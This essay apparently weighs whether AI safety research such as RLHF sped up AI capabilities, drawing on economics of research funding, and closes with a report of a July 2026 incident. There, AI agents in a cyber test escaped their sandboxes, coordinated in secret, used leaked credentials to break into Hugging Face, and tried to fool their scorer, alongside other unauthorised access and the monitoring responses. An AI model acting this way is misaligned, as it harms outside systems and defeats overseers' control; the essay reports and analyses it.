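Comparing two of OpenAI's models gives a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on the answers human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences between them. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that.

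Neither observation resolves the dispute. OpenAI built both text-davinci models on GPT-3.5, so the earlier jump may have come from a better underlying model. OpenAI also tended to train each model on the best data it had at the time, so better data may explain some of text-davinci-003's advantage. text-davinci-002 was available for most of 2022 but caused far less excitement than ChatGPT, which Christiano can attribute to the lack of a free chat window and Habryka to the lack of RLHF. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT, which left no time to see how people would have responded to it by itself.

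The comparison also depends on what counts as RLHF. People's ratings also helped to train text-davinci-002, and the commenters disagreed about whether repeated training on highly rated answers counts as reinforcement learning. If Christiano's contribution was the reward model, OpenAI could still have had something like text-davinci-002 without him. If it was the whole idea of training language models on people's ratings, OpenAI might have had to rely on answers written by people. But around the time of InstructGPT, other groups were already training models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning, and any company with a powerful model had an obvious reason to try training it to follow instructions.

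Comparisons of typical answers may also miss what matters most to a company. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that journalists would trick each new corporate chatbot into saying something racist, and the company would then withdraw it or promise to do better. OpenAI put a remarkable amount of effort into preventing this, mainly through RLHF.

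In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney and soon became known for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took this as evidence for his view. Based on guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, he believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and he considered the result "economically unviable." He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

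Another commenter blamed poor training. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through reinforcement learning. Sydney also searched the web, so users could steer its replies by planting pages for it to find. Habryka was guessing how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so its behavior is fairly weak evidence about the best that supervised fine-tuning could do. It is better evidence that a large company could get a chatbot badly wrong even after ChatGPT had shown what was possible.

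Later methods suggest that the reinforcement learning step was replaceable, at least for people who knew that RLHF worked. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. But developers had already learned from RLHF to train on such comparisons, so the later method doesn't show how long companies would have taken to start doing so without the earlier safety research.

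### "Sooner and in a different way"

One commenter put the two objections to Christiano as a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work must have been neutral. If they wouldn't have, it was harmful because of its capability externalities.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He argued that, by the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would make no difference to AI progress either, since somebody else would have done it. He also rejected the second half of the dilemma, because anyone who finds a harm still has to weigh it against the benefits.

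He was right that the dilemma fails, but his reply doesn't show that RLHF did more good than harm. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers got an extra year to build on it and companies got an extra year to sell it. As in the model above, a displacement share that is equal for both effects can't change which is larger.

The timing could still favour either safety or sales, because an early result has no effect until somebody can use it. Suppose OpenAI had RLHF 18 months before anybody else would have. If safety researchers could build on it for 12 of those months and companies could put it in products only for the last three, the head start mostly helped safety, while the reverse would mean it mostly helped sales. Christiano's statement that his team worked on RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially" fits the first case.

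However, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected methods like debate to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile pursued approaches that work better with smaller models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. It suggests that much of the head start did not help safety.

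Christiano wanted developers to adopt RLHF, a flexible method that lets them change what they reward a model for, instead of a collection of hacks. If companies could have made equally attractive chatbots with the hacks, RLHF gave safety researchers something useful without adding to sales. But Habryka thought companies needed that flexibility. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed largely because developers couldn't keep them from making controversial remarks, and RLHF gave developers much finer control. Christiano's argument is strongest if this control matters more for aligning future systems than it did for selling chatbots in 2022.

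### Effects that neither estimate counted

The estimates in weeks all start from ChatGPT, but the safety project may already have sped up AI progress by encouraging OpenAI to build larger models. In a later conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, many of whom had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, Amodei recalled that RLHF "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that Amodei's safety team also scaled the models because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. This probably isn't just hindsight, since Amodei told a journalist in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and talk to about human values.

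If Amodei is right, Christiano's argument that others would have replaced his work is weaker than it looks. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have made something equally good without the earlier work on RLHF, because Schulman had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed. But if OpenAI scaled up GPT-3 partly so that researchers could do RLHF on it, then Schulman's turn to language models was partly a result of the safety project. Google, the obvious alternative to OpenAI, had originally decided not to scale up language models aggressively, as Christiano mentioned.

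Christiano partly agreed with this criticism. He thought the big argument that he and his colleagues had done harm came from safety-minded people helping to train language models, not from RLHF. He also pointed out that Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, and that Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. Others might have scaled up the models soon afterwards. People also say "the whole reason" in conversation about decisions that had several causes.

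A careful funder in 2018 would probably have missed this effect. The test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed would have shown whether RLHF made a given model more capable, but not that researchers who wanted to try RLHF would ask for a much bigger model. Asking whether companies would pay for RLHF wouldn't have revealed this either.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* also counts capability externalities among the method's faults, because reinforcement learning already improves models and could take them much further than imitation. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a reason to doubt that RLHF could take models that far. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that scores what people tend to like, and noted that a model soon learns to game it if training goes on too long. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve models on problems with checkable answers,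 such as mathematics and programming, where they don't need a model of human preferences. The warning was therefore more accurate about reinforcement learning in general than about human feedback. OpenAI's RLHF teams may still have helped by learning to run reinforcement learning on large language models, but neither Christiano nor Habryka tried to estimate how much.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen makes a broader criticism of alignment research. He argues that it makes commercial development of superhuman AI far more tractable without dealing with the dangerous power such AI would give people, such as helping a doomsday cult design a virus. He calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety" and wants more effort on safety that the market doesn't supply, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

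Nielsen's argument combines the harm objection with the redundancy objection, so it faces the same difficulty as the dilemma put to Christiano. It is more convincing about the field as a whole, since companies would find it harder to replace hundreds of alignment researchers than one. A foundation that supports much of the field should therefore worry about it more than a donor making one small grant.

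### Why capability researchers weren't already doing it

Habryka had argued for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely, because more capability researchers would have been working on RLHF if the lack of it were an important obstacle. Habryka said he might be misremembering. Christiano replied by restating his view that somebody was always going to develop RLHF, but he didn't say whether he had made the argument Habryka recalled.

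The argument reverses the commercial-demand rule, which treats companies' interest in research as a sign of harm. It treats their lack of interest as a sign that the research will do little harm. This borrows the reasoning behind efficient markets, where people expect an obvious bargain to be gone because somebody has already bought it. That reasoning works when many well-informed people are looking for bargains.

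Those conditions didn't hold for RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Most researchers Christiano spoke to before he started thought the approach was impractical, so their lack of interest reflected doubts about whether it would work, not about its value if it did. Few organisations had large language models to try it on, and none had a successful chatbot whose flaws were driving customers away. Capability researchers at OpenAI also had less reason to work on RLHF because their safety colleagues were already doing it. When a safety team takes on a commercially valuable problem early, the lack of other people working on it is weak evidence of how valuable it is.

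Christiano's own explanation of ChatGPT's success, that people had badly underestimated language models, also counts against the argument. If he was right, investors and rival companies had overlooked a big opportunity for months, and they could have overlooked the value of RLHF too.

A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a funder is 30% confident that a method would remove an important commercial obstacle. If it wouldn't, the funder thinks there is only a 5% chance that capability researchers would be working on it. If it would, the chance that they would already be working on it might be 90% in a mature market, but only 20% in a new one, where they are less likely to have noticed it. Finding that nobody is working on it should then lower the funder's confidence to about 4% in the mature market, but only to about 27% in the new one.

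The argument also requires a stronger assumption about the market than Christiano's claim that RLHF was bound to happen. His claim assumes only that companies would eventually discover the value of RLHF, whereas treating their lack of interest as evidence that it had little value assumes they would already have discovered any value it had. A funder can reasonably accept the first assumption and doubt the second, especially for a method that nobody has yet put into a product.

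Companies' lack of interest in a method is better evidence that it has little commercial value if they could easily test it today. Many companies now sell chatbots and employ people to improve them after the initial training. If somebody published a cheap way to make a chatbot more useful and none of these companies had adopted it a year later, a funder could conclude that it probably wouldn't increase sales much. The funder would learn much less from companies' lack of interest in a method that needs models ten times larger than any they have built, since they can't yet try it.

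## How much does outside funding add where firms already invest?

Christiano and Habryka couldn't settle how soon somebody else would have developed RLHF, because nobody can observe what would have happened after 2017 without OpenAI's safety team. Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether public money for research adds to what companies spend or replaces it. But governments have funded research in thousands of firms and many fields, so economists can compare those that received money with similar ones that didn't. Their evidence comes from energy, medicine and defence, and applies only partly to AI safety.

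### Why companies crowd into the same problems

Economic theory supports the redundancy objection up to a point. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model researchers who choose freely among open problems. They assume that whoever solves a problem first collects its full value to society. Even under this generous assumption, too many researchers work on "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return per researcher.

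For example, suppose solving problem A is worth 10 and solving problem B is worth 5. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either. Two researchers on the same problem have a 60% chance between them, because they mostly try the same ideas. If both work on A, the expected value to society is 6. If they split up, it is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. But the second researcher expects 3 from joining A, an equal share of the 6, and only 2.5 from working alone on B. So she joins A, which raises its expected value from 5 to 6 and lowers the first researcher's expected reward from 5 to 3.

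The crowding is worse when unsolved problems keep their value over time. A planner could leave some good problems for later, but a competing researcher can't wait because somebody else will solve them first. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that "good problems are tackled too soon." Each success also forces the losing researchers to drop their work and bear the cost of starting on something else.

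In rough calculations, the waste from competition could be small or very large. If researchers never move to a second problem, the best possible allocation of researchers is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one. If new problems keep arriving and switching costs 1 million per researcher, competition achieves only about 28% of the best possible value.

The bias disappears in some cases, such as when researchers can switch problems without any loss and never get in each other's way. The model also fixes the total number of researchers, so it doesn't describe a grant that trains new ones. By design, it leaves out problems that are worth much more to society than to a company. The model gives a funder a reason not to fund a tenth team on a popular problem, but it can't show that companies will adequately fund every problem they have some interest in.

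The same setup gives a rough estimate of how much sooner a problem would be solved with one more team. Suppose each team independently has a constant chance of solving the problem, at a rate of 10% per month, so one team takes ten months on average.

| Teams already working | Average wait without the grant | Average wait with one more team | Time advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 5 months | 5 months |
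| 2 | 5 months | 3.3 months | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 2 months | 1.7 months | 10 days |
| 10 | 1 month | 0.9 months | 3 days |

The time saved by adding a team shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams, and it grows with the difficulty of the problem. If each team has about a 1% chance per month of solving the problem, every figure in the table is ten times larger, and an eleventh team brings the result forward by about four weeks. A crowded field can still be worth funding if its problem is very hard.

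Competition also affects which version of a problem companies choose. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) argues that firms race towards discoveries that are easy but less valuable, and work on difficult ones when they can keep more of the benefit. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) adds that this racing gets worse as a field becomes more lucrative. Higher rewards attract more firms, and each then cares more about being first.

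In one example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value because the first has already helped. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, and inventing the drug first gives 11. If the drug is much quicker to develop, though, a firm with many rivals will pursue the drug first.

Bryan and colleagues then estimated the effect from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments introduced large vaccine subsidies. In the allocation that would have been best for society, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. When they assumed that firms collected the full social value of their inventions, 10.2% of that gap remained. The shortage therefore came mostly from firms' inability to collect the full benefits of a vaccine, with racing explaining a small part.

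An AI company that needs to stop a new jailbreak by Friday is in a similar position. It can block that particular attack or look for a defence against the whole family of attacks, and competition favours the quick fix. Fifty company researchers working on jailbreaks may therefore all be working on short-term fixes. Bryan and colleagues also suggest that a large non-profit that takes on the valuable long-term project may push companies further towards short-term ones, because the companies then have another rival for the larger reward.

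### Grants to small firms

Since the 1980s, the US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme has given grants to small firms developing commercial technology. Firms first compete for a small award to test an idea, and winners can then apply for a larger one to develop it. Two economists who studied the programme reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) tested whether the grants increased firms' research or merely went to firms that were already doing a lot of it. He studied firms involved in the programme between 1990 and 1992, and used the size of each government agency's budget for these grants to separate the two explanations. Agencies have to spend the whole budget, so a firm in a field with a well-funded agency wins more awards for reasons that have little to do with its own promise.

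In *The R&D Boondoggle*, an article for general readers, Wallsten reports that each larger award, worth about $500,000, reduced a firm's own research spending by about $530,000. The public money therefore seems to have replaced private money dollar for dollar. The grants also had no detectable effect on employment.

The spending result is uncertain. Only publicly traded companies have to disclose their research spending, so the estimate uses 81 observations from a sample of over 500 firms. Its margin of error runs from about $80,000 to about $980,000 per award, meaning an award could have replaced a little of a firm's own research spending or reduced it by nearly twice the grant.

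Wallsten blamed the selection criteria. Officials had instructions to pick proposals for their technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor would. He concluded that the government "should not fund the best, most commercially appealing proposals it receives." His conclusion is very close to the commercial-demand rule, and it came about 25 years before the September 2026 post that warned AI safety funders against work that companies have an incentive to do. But Wallsten argued only that the funding was redundant, and never suggested that a commercially appealing project would do harm.

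He also suggested comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. Howell later did this with records from the Department of Energy's part of the programme, where competitions averaged 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get money, and a separate office set the cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be alike, apart from the grant.

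*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found that an early award about doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital afterwards. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), the chance rises from 10% to 19%. The public money attracted private money, an effect called crowding in. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), a report to the department on over 4,500 firms, found that the early award left firms with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would otherwise have had.

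The effect on patents is less certain. In the 2019 report, Howell estimates an increase of about 250%, weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it. The National Academies, summarising her 2017 article, give "at least 30 percent." Grants probably do increase patenting, but a funder shouldn't rely much on the size of the estimates. Howell also can't see what a firm spent its grant on, or whether a patent came from the funded project.

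Her results for the larger, later award look more like Wallsten's. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview of her research published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, she reports no measurable effect beyond a small rise in patents. Almost 40% of the firms that won the first award never applied for the second, and a disproportionate share of those had raised venture capital. She thinks the grants crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many awards.

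The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Wallsten measured the research spending of publicly traded firms that applied for the larger award. In his wider sample of 513 firms, 61 had each won more than ten awards within three years. Howell found her strongest effects among young, small firms with few previous awards. Each award a firm had already won reduced the next award's effect on its patents by about 20%.

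Results from other countries are similarly mixed. Busom (2000) estimated that public funding fully replaced private research money in about 30% of the Spanish firms she studied, while Klette and Moen (1997) found little sign of replacement among high-technology firms in Norway. Toole and his co-authors (1999) reviewed 35 years of studies and called the findings "ambivalent."

### When the money goes to research outside the company

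Most AI safety grants pay universities, non-profits and independent researchers, so the closest comparison is public research whose results companies can use. Studies of such research have found more crowding in, where public funding leads companies to invest more of their own money.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) traced grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, to the company patents that later drew on the resulting research. Simply comparing research areas by funding would mislead, because the NIH might give more money to fields that were about to advance anyway. The study instead used quirks in the rules for reviewing applications, which gave some areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

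An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 patents by companies. The increase would have been zero if the public research had only replaced what companies were about to do. But patents measure companies' output, not their spending, so the study doesn't show whether companies increased their research budgets or got more out of the same ones. According to NBER's summary of the work (2019), public money has room to help because companies seldom develop basic research themselves, since the ideas are hard to take directly to market.

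Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, directly measured how companies' own research spending changed after governments spent more, using data on industries in many rich countries and individual firms in France. To avoid counting cases in which governments backed industries that were already growing, they used changes in defence research, which depend heavily on wars and politics. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

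The dollar value of that percentage depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. If the government funds $20 million of an industry's research and companies fund $60 million, 10% more public money is $2 million, and 5% more private money is $3 million. Each extra public dollar therefore brings in $1.50 from companies. If companies had funded only $20 million, it would bring in 50 cents. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, used an earlier estimate of 4.3% and still calculated that US defence research in 2004 had drawn in a roughly equal amount of company funding, because companies pay for most American research.

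Moretti and colleagues (2025) also found that public research in one country raises private research in the same industry elsewhere. Defence is an imperfect guide to philanthropy, however, because companies may spend more of their own money in the hope of winning the next weapons contract, and a foundation's grant to a university doesn't lead to such a contract. The estimates are also averages over whole industries, so they may not hold for a single grant of $200,000.

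### What decides whether money adds or replaces

Part of the difference comes from whether the firm was short of money. A small firm with a good idea but no collateral may be unable to borrow, so a grant lets it do work it couldn't otherwise do. Howell found stronger effects among firms that had more trouble raising money. A large firm that can raise money easily has usually funded its best projects already, so it can move its own money elsewhere when a grant arrives.

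The leading AI companies are clearly in the second group. If a foundation paid one of them to make its chatbot more polite, a reasonable guess is that the outcome would match Wallsten's result. A new company that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities may be in the first group, and a grant might help it find investors. So even if OpenAI would pay for a type of research, a small firm that proposes to do it may still lack funding.

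How much outside funding adds also depends on how close the work is to a product. A company can easily see the value of a finished method that raises next quarter's sales, so outside money for that method is likely to replace the company's own. Companies find it harder to justify paying for a theory that may lead nowhere. Public funding for such work can produce results that private research builds on, as NIH funding seems to have done. This supports the earlier suggestion that basic research on how networks learn could speed up AI even if no company would pay for it at first.

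The choice of funder also changes what the research produces. Howell and four co-authors studied researchers at 22 American universities who lost federal funding. Their chance of founding a high-technology company nearly halved and their chance of being named on a patent doubled, while they published less, especially basic work. Howell explains in the NBER overview that this happened partly because companies began funding their work and used contracts to claim the results.

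A safety researcher who follows the advice to ask a company for money may well get it and do similar work, but the company may then own the results. If the work is a defence that every developer needs, the public loses most of the benefit. If it would also make models more capable, secrecy may slow the spread of those capability gains. A funder therefore can't treat company and foundation grants as interchangeable, even when they support similar work.

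### How soon would somebody else have found it?

None of these studies shows how long a particular discovery would have taken without its discoverer. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. He also thought that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have been made by others too, if they had not given up when they saw the result in print.

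Merton's cases make it plausible that most important results would be found eventually. They can't show how common rediscovery is, because he collected examples of it, and those leave out discoveries made only once.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got closer to a measurement in *Scooped!*, a study of biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. Biologists deposit finished structures in a shared database that keeps them confidential until publication, so Hill and Stein could find pairs of teams that had each solved the same structure before either could see the other's answer. The team that came second was only about 2.5% less likely to publish, and its paper received about 20% fewer citations.

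In these races, the second team was at most months from the answer and often already had it. But Hill and Stein selected close races, and both teams in a race were looking for the same protein structure. Two groups trying to detect deception in language models may develop different methods, only one of which works. A rival in the same research area is therefore weaker evidence that work is redundant in AI safety than in protein research.

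AI companies catch up with one another quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

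Putting three months into the displacement formula would overstate how much research is redundant, because that gap partly reflects copying a published result rather than independent discovery. Google and DeepSeek could see from o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, even though OpenAI hadn't published its recipe. A team that knows something works can drop its other ideas and put more people and computers on that one. DeepSeek wasn't only imitating, though, since it had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, months before OpenAI's preview.

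The difference can change a funder's estimate a great deal. Suppose a grantee publishes a safety method that matters for 36 months, and companies adopt it after three months but would have taken 24 months to think of it without the publication. A funder who uses the three-month lag gets a displacement share of about 0.92, as in the earlier example. The correct time advance is 24 months, which gives a share of about 0.33. Using the lag makes quickly adopted work look redundant, even though quick adoption is a sign that people are using it.

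The same correction applies to harm. If companies needed the grantee's paper to find a method that also makes models more capable, the grant is responsible for two years of extra capability, no matter how quickly everybody caught up afterwards.

### When companies follow outsiders

Evidence on crowding in undermines the argument that a grant for commercially attractive safety work adds no capability externality because companies would have done the work anyway. A company's interest may mean that it would have done the work, in which case the grant causes little harm. But it may also mean that the company is ready to invest heavily once somebody else has shown that the idea works. The grant can then cause more harm than the project does on its own, because it also triggers the company's investment.

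Suppose no company would have started the earlier project, which has a safety gain of 10 and a capability harm of 4. If companies respond by doing half as much work again of the same kind, the gain becomes 15 and the harm 6, so the net value rises from 6 to 9. If they instead follow up only the part that sells, adding 1 to the gain and 8 to the harm, the gain becomes 11 and the harm 12, so the net value falls to −1. In the earlier formula, a harm of 12 would require a displacement share of −2, well outside the usual range of 0 to 1.

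At the defence industry's rate of $1.50 of private research for each public dollar, a $1 million grant would bring in $1.5 million from companies. If they spent four-fifths of that on making models more capable, the grant would lead to $1.2 million of capability research, more than its own value, even if the funded project included none. AI companies may respond much more or much less strongly than the defence industry, and nobody seems to have measured their response.

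Crowding in can also benefit safety. If outside research on control prompted Google DeepMind to set up its own team, the funders of that research deserve some of the credit for the team's work.

Follow-up of either kind is most likely when a project removes a doubt that had kept companies from doing similar work, as the first working demonstrations of RLHF did. The tenth team to patch a well-known jailbreak removes no such doubt, so companies have little new to follow. A funder who excuses a project's capability externality because companies would do the work anyway therefore needs evidence that they were already doing it, such as a team, a budget or a paper that predates the proposal.

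## What do companies do with the resources that outside research saves them?

Suppose a funder does find such evidence. A company has three engineers building a tool to catch AI agents that cheat on their tasks, and a budget for testing it. An outside group then publishes an equally good tool, and the company adopts it. The company may then move the engineers and the budget to another safety problem, to its chatbot or to training a larger model. Since the company would have had a tool either way, most of the effect of the outside group's grant depends on that choice. The model of a grant above included this effect as R without specifying its sign or size.

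### Why outside money may not raise the total

The writer who warned funders about redundant work in the September 2026 forum post also predicts where the freed resources go. The writer argues that a company pays for safety research to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits and regulation, and keeps paying until the next dollar would earn as much if spent on making AI more capable.

For example, suppose the next dollar of safety spending earns a company 30 ÷ S dollars, where S is the total spent on its safety so far, in millions. A dollar spent on capabilities always earns $1.50. The company spends $20 million on safety because the two returns are equal at that point. If a foundation then pays for $5 million of work that is just as useful to the company, the company cuts its own safety spending to $15 million and moves the other $5 million to capabilities. Total safety spending stays at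 $20 million, and it would rise only if the foundation spent more than $20 million.

The writer concludes that commercially useful safety work has roughly zero impact, or slightly negative impact because companies spend the savings on racing. Likewise, a safety researcher who takes a job at a company adds almost nothing by doing what it wants for commercial reasons, if it would otherwise have hired someone equally able. The writer thinks the researcher may still do some good, because people who care about catastrophes are less likely to pursue good scores while leaving the model deceptive. The company also has to pay her salary, whereas an outsider on a grant costs it nothing, so on this argument redundant work does slightly more harm when done outside a company.

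According to the writer, ordinary counterfactual reasoning gives the same answer if funders apply it widely enough. A funder who asks only whether someone else would have written the same paper could overlook a company cutting a different safety project in response.

A rough calculation supports the writer's view that small safety budgets limit the harm from racing. Olson's estimate that the industry's safety staff would fill one plane suggests about 300 people. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, the industry would spend $300 million on them. Suppose outsiders did a tenth of that work for free, and companies put the whole $30 million they saved into more capable models. If companies already spend at least $20 billion a year on capabilities, this would add at most 0.15%, or about half a day's spending. The harm would be small, but the funder would have spent $30 million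 without increasing safety work.

GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, faces a similar problem when it considers paying for mosquito nets that a government or an international fund would otherwise have bought. It calls this replacement "funging", and it estimates both how likely it is and how much good the other funder would do with the money it kept. Suppose a grant for nets does 10 units of good, there is a 40% chance that a government would have paid, and the government would do 5 units of good with the savings. The grant is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 units. If the other funder were an AI company whose next-best use of the money did 1 unit of harm, the grant would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 units. So a fairly high chance of replacement needn't rule a grant out.

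### Methods that make safety cheaper

Much outside research produces methods that let a company get more safety for each dollar it spends, whereas the budget argument treats this research as money added to the company's safety budget. When safety costs less, a company may buy more of it. Suppose a company spends $20 million to get 20 units of safety, and a published method halves the cost of each unit. How much the company then spends depends on how much it gains from extra safety.

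| What extra safety is worth to the company | New spending | Units of safety | Money freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond 20 units | $10 million | 20 | $10 million |
| The same amount for every doubling | $20 million | 40 | None |
| An amount that grows with the square root of safety | $40 million | 80 | None, and safety takes $20 million from other work |

The middle row uses the same returns as the foundation example. The cheaper method buys twice as much safety per dollar, but once the company has twice as much safety, each additional unit is worth half as much, so its spending doesn't change. The method therefore doubles the amount of safety without freeing any money, whereas the foundation's money replaced the company's own dollar for dollar.

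A company that only has to pass a fixed test, such as a regulator's minimum standard, is closest to the first row. A company that can sell its agents for riskier jobs as its safeguards improve is closer to the last row, although risk compensation may offset part of the gain.

Published research can free resources at every company that uses it, but no company can cut more than it was already spending on safety. If a developer spends $1 million on safety and receives $5 million of usable work, it can cut at most $1 million, so the total safety work it has rises from $1 million to at least $5 million. Free methods therefore add the most at companies that do the least safety work themselves, provided those companies have people who can implement them. A company like xAI, which seems to lack a meaningful safety team, may not.

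### Why preventing accidents may reduce effort

The writer gives more weight to how accidents push companies and governments to take safety seriously. The resulting safety work and regulation prevent accidents, and then people worry less. The writer compares this cycle to a thermostat. If outsiders add safety work, accidents become rarer and everybody else eventually does less, just as a heater runs less when somebody lights a fire in the room.

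This concern applies even to work that no company would have done, so showing that a project isn't redundant doesn't answer it. It also doesn't imply that safety settles at an adequate level. People respond to accidents they can see, and a system that only pretends to be well behaved would cause few visible accidents until it was too late. The cycle may not run smoothly either, because problems can go unnoticed for months and then appear all at once.

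The writer wants as many warnings as possible while giving up as little safety as possible, and the best way to do this depends on how capable AI has become. While AI systems can't take over the world even without restraints, strict control measures mostly hide failures that people could learn from. Once unrestrained systems could take over, control becomes essential. When control no longer works, the outcome depends on whether the systems are aligned. The writer therefore suggests preparing control methods now and perhaps keeping them secret until companies need them, but is unsure when companies should start installing them or how long that would take. Tests that demonstrate misbehaviour look useful because they raise concern, though they can also lead a company to fix a problem before outsiders hear of it. Ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying treaties have little effect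 on today's accidents, so the thermostat is no reason to avoid them.

The writer's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The writer thinks that the effort people would consider adequate had been rising as AI became more capable, and that OpenAI's effort hadn't kept up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it ran the models as agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In the main test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

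Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to succeed. They found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Ajeya Cotra took part in an independent investigation by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

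Most of the agents had already obtained their flags through a shortcut. They kept going to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some of the company's internal datasets and service credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

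Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the attack. According to a technical report by OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, patched it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

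### What the companies did next

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and it now requires automatic monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff are supposed to stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

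OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing power for investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The delays to training may well have cost more, but OpenAI refers only to "great cost".

The attack also led a rival to change its practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. The company found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had overlooked the earliest case, in April, for about three months. Anthropic paused cybersecurity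 tests by outside partners and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It built a program that blocks agents when they try to escape a test, and later added tests for the kinds of behaviour involved.

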